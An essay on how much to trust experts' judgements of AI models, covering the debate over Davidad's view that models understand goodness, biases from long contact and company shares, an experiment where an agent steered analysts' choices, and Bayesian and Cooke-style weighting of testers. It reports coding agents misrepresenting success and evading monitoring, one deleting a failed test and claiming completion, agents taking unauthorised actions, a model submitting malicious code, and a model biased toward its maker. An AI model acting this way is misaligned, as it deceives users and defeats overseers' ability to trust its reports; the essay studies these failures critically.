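The people who know a model best have usually spent a lot of time with it or work for the company that made it. Either could bias their judgement. In 2026 the AI researcher Ivan Vendrov posed this problem as a dilemma about Davidad, the safety researcher who thinks recent models have grasped what it means to be good. Davidad had long taken the danger of AI very seriously, and his earlier plan for reducing it involved a formal model of the entire world. According to Vendrov, Davidad then changed his mind mostly by talking to language models for thousands of hours.

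Vendrov argued that either Davidad was wrong and the models had misled one of the people who understood the danger best, or he was right and the main technical problem of AI safety was basically solved, so its researchers could stop work.

### What Davidad claims

Vendrov later agreed that this summary did not fairly represent Davidad's view, and added a quotation from him. *Dialogue* (2026), an unedited written exchange between Davidad and the critic Gabriel Alfour, contains a fuller and more qualified version of his view.

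Davidad calls good a "natural abstraction", meaning roughly a concept that very different minds would all arrive at if they were capable enough. He compares it to integration in calculus, where the central idea is simple but using it takes many seemingly unrelated tricks. He would expect aliens to have mostly the same tricks.

Until about 2012, he believed that a mind superhuman at everything else would be superhuman at morality too. He later concluded from AlphaZero and similar programs that strategic skill could develop without morality. He still thinks it can, but he now believes that the most efficient way to acquire strategic skill involves learning and correcting almost all human concepts, which would make it much easier to get a model to behave well.

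He says the models often try to deceive their users and that he notices subtle deceptions every day. He compares such a model to a student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in the exam. The student's mistakes differ in kind from those of someone who never understood it, and practice is more likely to fix them. He attributes much of the deception to reinforcement learning and to hostile instructions from the companies that deploy the models.

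He thinks that if AI systems keep improving themselves, they are now likely enough to turn out good that the benefits outweigh the risks. He did not think so a year earlier.

Davidad says existing tests measure goodness poorly, but that people with more than 1,000 hours of practice can get a pretty good sense of a new model in about two hours. He confirms the most important part of Vendrov's account, saying that his confidence returned "as a result of talking to LLMs about it". He also cites other evidence, including the Claude Opus models' progress and the research on emergent misalignment, which suggests to him that good behaviour might also spread from narrow training. He says he sensed AI's abilities accelerating in 2024 before anyone could measure it. This is one reported success, and it would be stronger evidence if he also listed his other hunches.

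### Other ways to answer the dilemma

One reply to Vendrov was that talking to models gives some evidence about their character, but not enough for such a large conclusion. Davidad might be overconfident, as experts often are. The models might also behave well because of safety researchers' hard work, in which case that work should continue. Vendrov answered that conclusive evidence was unlikely, so people would have to take both possibilities seriously.

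A commenter on the dialogue pointed out that a model may know what "good" means and not care about being good. Conversation is decent evidence of that knowledge, but what models do when they have work to finish is better evidence of their conduct.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions with AI agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. A user who read only its cheerful summary would have thought the agent helpful and honest.

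Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute later analysed a July 2026 test in which Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project. When researchers separately asked the model about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful, so anyone who relied on that answer would have misjudged how the model had behaved.

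Davidad expects lapses of this sort, especially in coding, so they don't refute him. But he treats the deception as noise from flawed training and the moral conversation as a sign of the models' underlying tendencies. A sceptic could argue that the deception shows those tendencies and that training produced the moral conversation. More conversation can't settle which view is right.

Even a model that is good now might have bad successors. One of Vendrov's critics expected future AI to differ from today's as much as a brain with a prefrontal cortex differs from one without. Davidad's answer relies on his theory that if good is a natural abstraction, more capable systems should understand it better. His hours of conversation with current models can support that theory only indirectly, because nobody has yet talked to the more capable ones.

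### How contact could change the judge

Alfour thinks that anyone who spends long enough with something adapts to it, however clever they are. They come to expect one thing to follow another because they have seen the sequence so often. They develop a taste for small differences, as someone would after inspecting thousands of portraits of the same politician. They also start to imagine how it would react to each of their ideas. A person can change in all these ways without making any identifiable mistake.

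Davidad agrees that this happens and says he deliberately amplified it to learn more from the models. He says he would have stayed away from them if his priority had been keeping his own judgement sound, but he thought understanding them was worth the risk.

Others in the discussion Vendrov started suspected that affection, more than manipulation, distorts judgement. One argued that people who love a subject tend to play down what is terrible about it, as some economists do with capitalism and some military enthusiasts do with war, but still know far more about it than most people. If so, a listener could trust them on the details while discounting their overall verdict. Another suggested that each friendly hour with Claude makes it harder to imagine, at a gut level, that it could ever betray anyone.

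Enthusiasm would be common among heavy users even if using the models changed nobody's opinion of them. Suppose 1,000 people try a model and half of them like it. If 40% of those who like it go on to use it for 1,000 hours, and only 5% of the others do, then almost 90% of the experienced users will be people who liked it from the start. Alfour makes a similar point about people who get nothing intelligible from the models and stop using them.

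Alfour also says that he and others had expected Davidad to change his mind. If long contact with the models would have persuaded Davidad that they were good whether or not they were, his change of mind is very little evidence about them. However, Alfour mentioned this expectation only after Davidad had changed his mind, so it has the same weakness as Davidad's hunch about 2024.

Davidad's defence is to insist on honesty and learn to detect increasingly subtle deceptions. Alfour considers this dangerous because someone who stops finding deceptions may just have reached the limit of what they can detect. Davidad replies that he still finds them daily. This shows that he can still see the models' faults, but he may not give them the right weight.

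### An experiment with 50 analysts

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how far an AI agent can influence professionals in about an hour. The participants were fifty analysts with experience in causal inference, which uses statistics to distinguish causes from mere correlations. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to study an advisory programme for farms in a fictional cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it.

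The analysts had to make four choices, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure the crop per hectare or the yield relative to operating costs. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice, and nobody told the analysts. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it (Cornelißen, 2026, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*).

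Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. If analysts followed the agent on a share *s* of the choices and split evenly on the rest, they would agree with it on *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 of all choices. Setting this to 0.86 gives *s* = 0.72, so the results look as though the analysts had followed the agent on 72% of the choices and flipped a coin on the rest.

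Having an opinion beforehand only partly protected analysts from the agent's influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them.

The analysts rarely acknowledged this influence. In their written answers, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They were influenced about as much as the others, according to OBOZ.UA, a Ukrainian news site. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

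The effect on the final recommendation was less clear. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending the programme. This difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis. But in a second analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used the four coin flips for the earlier choices to predict whether analysts recommended expanding or ending the programme. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. This is weaker evidence because they had not planned the analysis in advance.

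TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that being persuaded by a sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's intellectual independence. This is a fair defence of each analyst, but it doesn't help someone who receives the report. The agent argued successfully for whichever option the coin had picked, so the analyst's signature is better evidence of how the coin landed than of an independent view of the farms.

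The experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues has other limits. They used one artificial task and made the agent lean more strongly than it might in ordinary work. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less. The team registered its plan only after the first 17 analysts had begun. Eleven other analysts chose to work without AI, and six of them made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it. Those 11 were less experienced on average, so the difference may not be due to the agent, but avoiding AI could also have drawbacks.

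People also failed to notice what influenced their judgement long before AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the asking prices of houses. The prices swayed the valuations of experienced estate agents as much as those of students, but the students admitted this and the agents largely denied it.

This shows that a person's feeling that they thought independently is poor evidence that they did. It doesn't show that Davidad is mistaken. The analysts were choosing between statistical methods, whereas he was judging the models themselves, and he openly says that the models influenced him.

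The danger may be greater across a whole field. Cornelißen reports that an agent without instructions to favour any option made the same five choices in 91% of runs. If ten teams use that agent and reach the same conclusion, an outsider may count ten independent judgements when there was little more than one. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive scientist M. J. Crockett had warned of something similar in *Doing more but learning less* (2024). They describe "monocultures of knowing", in which researchers favour the questions and methods that suit AI and wrongly believe they have explored all the possibilities.

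AI agents can also reproduce a belief that people give them. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned opposite beliefs often drew opposite conclusions from the same data. They tried various analyses and tended to select the ones that fitted their assigned belief. A researcher already convinced that a model is safe, or that it is dangerous, could therefore get an agent to support that view.

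### Salaries, shares and causes

Laboratory staff can examine unreleased models and internal results that outsiders see only with the company's permission, as METR did at Anthropic. Many staff also own shares in their employer. Suppose an engineer owns shares worth $2 million, and delaying a launch would lower the share price by 10%. An honest warning that delayed the launch would cost the engineer $200,000, and might also damage friendships and promotion prospects.

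This interest doesn't make every statement by an insider equally suspect. The employees who said in November that unreleased models were unsafe were speaking against it, so they probably weren't trying to raise the share price. It's possible, though, because calling a model "too dangerous to release" also makes it sound impressive. An insider who reassures the public just before a launch deserves more suspicion.

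The analysts study can be read in the same way. Anthropic sells the agent, and customers who want to keep control of their decisions will not welcome the main result. Anthropic's commercial interest gives more reason for caution about the finding that the agent's users made few serious errors, and Herdağdelen and colleagues did warn readers not to credit the agent for it.

Colleagues can also pass a bias on to each other. One participant in the Vendrov discussion worried that laboratory staff talk all day to unreleased models that may be more persuasive and have unfinished safeguards. If a model misleads one of them, the others may hear the mistaken idea from a sensible person they trust and have no particular reason to suspect that it came from a model.

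A company's interests may bias the judgement of even people it doesn't pay. Qureshi, summarising an interview with Owain Evans, describes tests in which researchers asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower odds when the user mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not when the company was Google or OpenAI. An independent auditor who owned no shares could pick up such a bias by using Claude to help assess Anthropic. The auditor could check for it by asking the same question with the companies' names swapped.

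Critics outside the laboratories have interests too. Someone who has warned for years that AI will turn against people probably has readers, donors and friends who believe it, and would lose some of them by saying that the models had turned out well. Davidad said that Alfour's own projects assume people should coordinate to slow AI down. Davidad himself gave up a position he had held for years, so he was not protecting his recent reputation. But he also returned to a belief he had held when he was younger, so he would have put up little resistance to a model that encouraged it.

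The biases of insiders and critics don't simply cancel out. An insider who owns shares in the company may know the result of a decisive experiment, while a critic committed to a cause may know only that the company hasn't published it. Averaging their opinions would lose much of what the insider knows, so it would be better to require the insider to show the result to someone with no stake in it.

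### Matching safeguards to biases

Selling shares removes one financial interest but does nothing about affection for a model, so an organisation has to know which bias it is trying to reduce.

| Source of bias | Possible safeguard | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Affection for a familiar model | People who have never used the model grade records of its conduct, without its name | They may miss signs that a practised reader would catch |
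| One-sided advice from an agent | The judge writes down a view first, then asks for the best case for each option | The judge may still switch to the agent's view |
| Many teams using the same model | Some teams use another model, or none | Different models may share the same leanings |
| Shares and salary | Someone with no stake in the company reviews the evidence and decides | Friendships, or hopes of a future job there |
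| A critic's cause or reputation | The critic names in advance a result that would change their mind | They may choose one that is very unlikely to occur |

Cornelißen recommends that people write down which way they lean before consulting an agent. This probably won't keep their judgement independent by itself, since analysts who had already taken a side usually gave it up when the agent favoured the other option, but it would at least record how often the agent changed their minds.

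Vendrov suggested a more drastic safeguard, a "strategic reserve" of safety researchers who don't talk to models. Davidad had been giving similar advice since late 2024, in case the models' influence spread through the field. These researchers would struggle to stay isolated, because colleagues would keep showing them transcripts. One participant in the discussion already read model output only when well rested, and only with a partner or after someone else had reviewed it. That person also decided to stop reading Janus, because Janus had selected or promoted so much of the output they had seen.

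Researchers who never talk to models will be bad at noticing the models' quirks, so a reserve of such researchers would be more useful for judging experiments that other people have run. Laboratories should choose its members at random from willing researchers, including some who like the models, because a reserve made up only of people who already avoid models would have its own bias.

### Telling insight from capture

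One participant suspected that talking to AIs had made Janus's taste worse, partly because Janus had vouched for an AI-written comment that the participant found ordinary. Another reader found the same comment interesting, and the first conceded that Janus's taste might always have been like that. A simple test could show whether a judge's standards have changed. Researchers could mix transcripts the judge rated two years ago, undated, with new ones and ask the judge to rate them all. If the judge now rates the old transcripts much higher, their standards have shifted. The change might still be an improvement, so researchers would also need to check whether the new ratings predict the models' conduct better than the old ones did.

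Davidad's claim about two-hour assessments is specific enough to test. Researchers could take 20 models that are equally pleasant in conversation and flip a coin for each to decide whether to train it to misreport its work. An experienced judge would talk to each model for two hours and say whether it had been trained this way. A guesser would get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time. A good score would support the claim that practised people can detect things in conversation that others miss, at least for planted faults, but it would not show that a model will stay good after it has redesigned itself.

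To find out how contact with models affects people's judgement, researchers would have to assign it at random. Some newcomers could spend 200 hours talking to models while others spend the same time studying records of the models' work. Both groups would then predict how a mixture of sound and faulty models will behave. Contact has taught the first group something if they predict better, and has biased them if they become more favourable towards sound and faulty models alike. It could easily do both, in which case a laboratory would be wise to let them look for faults but have someone else decide whether to release a model.

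## How to turn an expert's judgement into evidential weight

Anyone deciding whether to release a model has to judge how much a tester's opinion should change their mind. One way is to treat the opinion like a medical test result, and ask how often the tester objects to models with a serious fault and how often to models without one. The tester may be unable to explain an objection, but anyone with a full record of past objections can still count how many were right.

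### Warnings and silences

Dividing the rate of objections to faulty models by the rate of objections to sound ones gives the likelihood ratio. It enters a simple rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a fault before the tester has spoken, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Odds of *a* to *b* are the same as a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

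In an invented example, 5% of a company's updates have a serious fault, so the prior odds of a fault are 1 to 19. A tester flags 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones, so the likelihood ratio for a flag is 4. A flag raises the odds to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%.

Counting cases gives the same low figure, even though the tester catches most faults. Out of 2,000 updates, 100 are faulty and 1,900 are sound. The tester flags 60 of the faulty ones and 285 of the sound ones, so only 60 of the 345 flagged updates have a fault.

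The tester's silence is also evidence. They stay silent about 40% of faulty updates and 85% of sound ones, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.47 and lowers the probability of a fault from 5% to about 2.4%.

Warnings and silences from the same person can differ greatly in weight. A more reserved tester might flag only 30% of faulty updates and 1% of sound ones. A flag from this tester raises the probability of a fault to 61%, while silence lowers it only to 3.6%, so the company should take the warnings very seriously but find little reassurance in silence.

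A single accuracy figure would hide all this. The first tester is right about 84% of the time. Someone who approved every update without looking would be right 95% of the time, but their approval would be worthless as evidence. Outsiders can't work out a likelihood ratio for the testers who were uneasy about GPT-4o, because OpenAI has not published how often they raised false alarms.

The prior odds also matter greatly. If a new training method had caused serious faults in half of the updates that used it, the first tester's flag would raise the probability of a serious fault from 50% to 80%. If only 1% of updates had serious faults, the same flag would raise it to about 4%.

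### When a second opinion adds something

Suppose a second tester with the same record also flags the update. If the two judged independently, the company can multiply the odds by 4 again, which gives 16 to 19, or a probability of about 46%. If the second tester copied the first, the probability stays at 17%.

"Independently" has a special meaning here. Two good testers will often agree, because both respond to real faults. The multiplication requires only that, among faulty updates, the first tester's flag makes the second's no more likely, and that the same holds among sound ones. Goldman gives a formula that also covers testers who influence each other. If *H* is the claim that the model is faulty, and *X* and *Y* are the two flags, their combined ratio is

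[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)]

For a copied flag, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so the bracket changes nothing. Most real cases lie between copying and independence. If the second tester copies the first half the time and judges independently the other half, the second bracket comes to about 1.4 instead of 4, so the second flag loses most of its value as evidence.

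| What the company hears | Combined ratio | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 5% |
| One flag | 4 | 17% |
| A flag and a copy of it | 4 | 17% |
| A flag, and another from someone who copies half the time | 5.6 | 23% |
| Two independent flags | 16 | 46% |
| One flag and one independent silence | 1.9 | 9% |
| One silence | 0.47 | 2.4% |

A small group can outweigh a much larger one whose members aren't independent. If ten people flag an update but nine are repeating the tenth, their combined ratio is still 4. Two independent people who don't flag it are enough to cancel that ratio and leave the probability slightly below 5%. Goldman similarly would not advise a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

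Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that agreement can sometimes add evidence even when it isn't independent, and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The choice of whom to copy may be informative. If several engineers defer to one tester because they have seen that tester's warnings come true, their deference is a reason to raise the estimate of the tester's ratio. But the engineers have learned nothing new about the model, and a company that already has the tester's record gains little from knowing that they defer to the tester.

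### From a probability to a decision

A 17% chance of a fault means that the update is probably sound. Whether to release it depends on the cost of each mistake.

Suppose releasing a faulty model is ten times as bad as holding back a sound one. If the probability of a fault is *p*, the expected loss is 10*p* from releasing and 1 − *p* from holding, so holding is better whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. One flag from the first tester is enough to raise *p* above that threshold, even though the tester's evidence is modest and five out of six such flags are false alarms.

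If holding back a sound update counts as one unit of loss, releasing all 2,000 updates would lose 1,000 units and holding them all back would lose 1,900. Holding back only the flagged updates would lose 685 units, 400 from the 40 faults that the tester missed and 285 from the false alarms.

The same tester's opinion might not affect the decision if the costs were different. If a faulty release is only three times as costly as holding back a sound one, the threshold is 25%, and the company should wait for a second independent flag. If it is 100 times as costly, the threshold is about 1%. Even an update that the tester has passed is riskier than that, so the company should hold every update until it has better evidence. Holding an update can mean just another day of tests, which costs far less than cancelling a launch, so weaker warnings justify it.

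A company with no track record for its testers can work backwards from the probability a warning would have to produce. Raising a 5% probability above 9% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, so the company only has to ask whether the tester is about twice as likely to object to a faulty model as to a sound one. That question is much easier to answer than how good the tester is overall.

### Short records

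Suppose a specialist makes eight yes-or-no predictions about experiments on models and gets six right. It would be rash to conclude that the specialist's true accuracy is 75%, because someone who guesses at random has a 14% chance of doing at least as well. If ten people guess, there is a 79% chance that at least one of them gets six or more right, and that person may be the one who gets noticed.

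The usual correction adds some imaginary earlier predictions, half of them right. If the specialist got *r* right out of *n*, and the judge adds *m* imaginary ones, the estimated accuracy is

(*r* + *m*/2) / (*n* + *m*)

A judge who starts by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely should use *m* = 2, which gives 7 out of 10, or 70%. A sceptic who starts with the equivalent of 20 earlier predictions at chance gets 16 out of 28, or about 57%. If the specialist's mistakes are equally common in both directions, these accuracies correspond to likelihood ratios of 2.3 and 1.3 respectively, so the starting assumption has affected the result more than the record has.

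A longer record reduces the difference. Someone who is right 60 times out of 80 gets an estimate of 74% from the even start and 70% from the sceptical one. Until records are that long, the starting point should depend on the subject. The sceptical start is better for predictions about which of two research methods will win, because the specialists tested so far have beaten chance by only a little. It is probably too harsh for a heavy user's predictions about a familiar model.

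Records of this kind can also help combine the judgements of people who disagree. *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* (Martini and Sprenger, 2015) describes a result for independent forecasters answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. The group is most accurate if each vote has a weight proportional to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the voter's accuracy. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the voters' likelihood ratios, *p*/(1 − *p*). One person who is right 90% of the time has a ratio of 9, and so outvotes three people who are right 65% of the time (combined ratio 6.4) but not four (11.9).

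### Cooke's method of weighting experts

Since the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke has developed a way to score experts when the question that matters has no known answer. Organisations have used it to assess nuclear safety, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets, and it helped guide decisions during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

The experts answer two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the organisation cares about. The calibration questions come from the same field, and the organisers know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

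Cooke calculates an expert's weight by multiplying two scores, one for statistical accuracy and one for information. The accuracy score is the probability that someone whose ranges were accurate would do at least as badly by chance. If four out of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, that probability is only about 1%. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, since anyone can be accurate by giving a very wide range. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off get no weight. Accuracy scores can differ by a factor of thousands within a panel, while information scores differ much less, so an expert can't make up for inaccurate ranges by making them narrow.

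Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 such studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the usual 5% level, even though they had already been selected for their credentials.

Cooke and colleagues also checked whether the differences between experts were just luck. They randomly shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, which broke up the answers of any consistently good or bad expert. The real panel's average accuracy score beat 95% of the shuffled ones in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas luck alone would have produced that result in two or three. They still thought luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

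One question in their data shows why the method of combining opinions matters. In 2016, American inspectors tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for salmonella, and 48 experts estimated how many were positive. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but the true number was 200. When the analysts combined the experts' full ranges into one distribution and took its middle value, the result was close to 200, whether or not they gave better experts more weight.

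Across all the studies, averaging experts' middle estimates produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining their ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with Cooke's weights. The ratio of these figures suggests that most of the benefit came from asking experts how unsure they were, because errors with equal weights were only about 13% larger than with Cooke's weights.

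### Does unequal weighting beat a plain average?

In early comparisons, Cooke's method scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) gives two reasons to doubt this advantage. The comparisons used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, and they judged the results by Cooke's own formula.

Robert Clemen had tried to remove the first problem by leaving out one question at a time, setting the weights on the rest, and checking how well the panel predicted the missing answer. Cooke's weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two researchers later extended this test and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none across 40.

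Cooke replied that leaving out one question is unfair to his method. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain why with a coin. One expert says that the chance of heads is 80%, and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. But if the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The combined forecast then gives tails a 32% chance, and the analyst tests it on the removed tail. Removing a head instead favours the second expert, so the test always gives extra weight to whichever expert was wrong about the missing answer.

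Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%, using every possible split. Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues extended the set. This answers the objection about reusing questions but doesn't fully answer the one about the formula, because the score was still the product of accuracy and information. Equal weights were more accurate, averaging 0.54 against 0.43, but Cooke's weights scored higher overall because they gave narrower ranges. An organisation that mainly worries about outcomes outside the range might reasonably prefer equal weights.

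Another result does not depend on Cooke's formula. Earlier researchers tested about 75 million predictions on questions not used to set the weights, and the middle estimate from Cooke's weights was closer to the truth 74% of the time. The predictions came from only 62 studies, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

An example shows why it is sensible to weight experts cautiously. Suppose two experts independently estimate how often a model will flatter its users, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The better expert's squared error averages 1 and the other's averages 4. Weighting their estimates equally gives an average squared error of 1.25. The ideal weights, 80% and 20%, reduce it to 0.80. Moving only halfway to those weights, to 65% and 35%, reduces it to 0.91, achieving three-quarters of the possible improvement. But mistaking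 the worse expert for the better and reversing the ideal weights raises the error to 2.6.

Martini and Sprenger report a general theorem to the same effect. For independent, unbiased experts, any set of weights between equal and ideal will beat the plain average, even if it ranks some experts wrongly. They still put the burden of proof on those who want unequal weights, because organisations can easily choose a misleading measure of skill. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, a 2026 paper on panels of AI models, similarly found that equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, and that Cooke's weights helped most when some were unreliable.

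### Unpublished experiments as calibration questions

AI laboratories are unusually well placed to use this method because they run many experiments that they don't publish. Finding good calibration questions is often the hard part, and Cooke and colleagues suggest drawing them from unpublished experiments like these.

The organisers might ask experts to predict what percentage of a model's replies would contain a lie after fine-tuning on a given sample of data. They could score everyone against the results the same afternoon. Panels in Cooke's recent studies typically answered about ten questions, and a laboratory could supply far more.

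As in the study proposed earlier, the organisers should draw the experiments at random. They could not ask staff about work the staff had already heard of, so laboratories would have to exchange questions or let an outside body keep them. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends asking about future events rather than past ones, which is a reason to include some experiments that are still running.

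The questions should also cover several models. Ten experiments on one model may all depend on a single quirk, and an expert who happens to know it would score well on all ten. The method can then give that person nearly all the influence. In simulations with eight experts and 20 related questions, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that the optimised weights went almost entirely to one or two experts. A laboratory using such weights would have little protection against whatever those experts tend to overlook.

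A more basic difficulty is that skill at the calibration questions may not carry over to the target question. Martini and Sprenger compare an economist and a political scientist who both forecast China's growth over 50 years. The economist has an excellent record on inflation and debt, and the political scientist has one on political upheaval. Which record is relevant depends on which of these will shape China's economy, and nobody knows that in advance. Likewise, although experiments on small models can show who understands fine-tuning, we can't use them to tell who would recognise a large model that was hiding its intentions.

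### When to defer and when to reason for oneself

Some philosophers reject the idea of weighing an expert's opinion against one's own. Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, holds that an authority's word should pre-empt the listener's reasons. The listener still has those reasons but doesn't use them, as a driver stops at a red light without considering whether stopping is worthwhile this time.

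Raz argues for this from track records. Suppose you are wrong more often than the authority, and you form your own view first, then give the authority's view some extra weight. You will make mistakes at the authority's rate when you end up agreeing with it and at your own, higher rate when you still disagree, so you would do better to follow the authority every time. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and the subject has to predict the next colour. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern by choosing green on about 75% of trials, and are right only 62.5% of the time.

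Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argues that pre-emption leaves a listener defenceless when an authority says something absurd. Zagzebski's example is a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. Zagzebski says the patient may then stop regarding the doctor as an authority, but Lackey points out that the patient can recognise the absurdity only by using the knowledge that was supposed to be set aside. A listener who followed an expert except when certain the expert was wrong would be right more often than one who always followed the expert. Pre-emption also gives no guidance when two authorities disagree, which is the usual situation with AI.

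Lackey would have us treat experts as advisers whose testimony we weigh with all the other evidence, as a jury does. Likelihood ratios let us do this with numbers, and they show what is right in Raz's argument. Suppose a question is evenly balanced, an expert is right 80% of the time, and you are right 60% of the time, independently. The expert is then 86% likely to be right if you agree and 73% likely if you disagree. So you should side with the expert every time, as Raz says, but your own view should change how confident you are. That change can matter a great deal when a decision depends on whether a risk is above or below 9%.

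Lackey also thinks advisers are easier to identify than authorities, because a listener can judge who explains clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind. These are good qualities in an adviser, but someone with a false theory can have all of them. They are more useful for choosing between two people with similar track records than as a substitute for a track record.

Judging for yourself makes most sense when the expert can show you the evidence. The essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* borrows an idea from the study of causes. If sprinklers run at night and make the pavement slippery, knowing that it is night is a reason to walk carefully. But once you know whether the sprinkler is on, knowing the time adds nothing. In the same way, when a tester says that a model cheated on a coding test, the tester's reputation is a reason to believe it. Once the tester produces the transcript, anyone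 who can read the code can see the cheating, and the reputation hardly matters.

Listeners can judge an expert's argument for themselves only as far as they can follow it. Someone who finds an interpretability paper convincing but can't check its methods has mostly learned that it is well written. They should give more weight to its authors' record, and to other specialists' attempts to find mistakes, than to their own impression.

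### Reporting two opinions

An expert who has listened to colleagues can report two opinions, what the evidence suggests to them personally (often called an independent impression) and what they believe after taking everyone else's views into account. The reference entry *independent impression* credits Gregory Lewis with a similar distinction, between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

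Mixing up the two can badly mislead a decision-maker. In the earlier example, a company's first tester flags an update. Suppose a second tester tries it and notices nothing wrong, but reports being worried too out of respect for the first tester. The company counts two independent flags and puts the chance of a fault at 46%. If the second tester had reported their independent impression, the company would have counted one flag from two testers and put the chance at 9%.

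The error can also go the other way. A tester who notices something odd may say nothing because three colleagues seem content, but each of them may be silent for the same reason.

The testers' log proposed earlier would prevent both mistakes, because it records impressions before anyone talks. Testers who later change their minds could add a second figure. Anyone combining the opinions should use the first figures, since the second ones already reflect other people's evidence. A tester who has to act alone should use their second figure.

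Researchers have a reason to act on their own impressions when choosing what to study. A commenter on the post *Independent impressions* argued that if everyone relies on the same combined view, they may all work on the most likely scenario, whereas people who follow their own impressions will cover many. This is a good argument for a field of several hundred researchers, but it doesn't apply to a release, where there is only one decision and other people bear the consequences of a mistake.

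### How much weight for each kind of question

The weight of an intuitive judgement depends partly on whether it is a warning or a reassurance, and the difference is largest for hidden dispositions. Suppose an experienced judge would find nothing wrong with 95% of models that had a hidden fault and 99% of those that didn't. A reassurance then lowers a 5% probability of a hidden fault only to 4.8%. A warning is five times as likely for a faulty model as for a sound one, so it raises the same 5% to 21%. These figures are invented too, and nobody has measured the real ones for any kind of question, so the table gives only rough bands. A judgement with large weight multiplies or divides the odds by at least 10, one with modest weight by 2 to 10, and one with little weight by less than 2.

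| Question | Evidence of expertise available | Weight of an intuitive judgement |
|---|---|---|
| How does a model act in ordinary use? | Predictions of a model's replies, which anyone can check within minutes | Large for common behaviour in a model the judge knows well; modest for a new model; little for how often a rare fault occurs |
| How will a change in training alter it? | Predictions made before training runs, and calibration questions from unpublished experiments | Modest for someone with a good record on similar changes; otherwise little |
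| What hidden dispositions does it have? | Blind tests on models with planted faults, but almost no feedback on natural ones | Modest for a warning that points to something others can check; little for a reassurance |
| How will future systems behave? | Scored forecasts over months or a few years, mostly about what models can do | Little, even from someone with a good short-range record |
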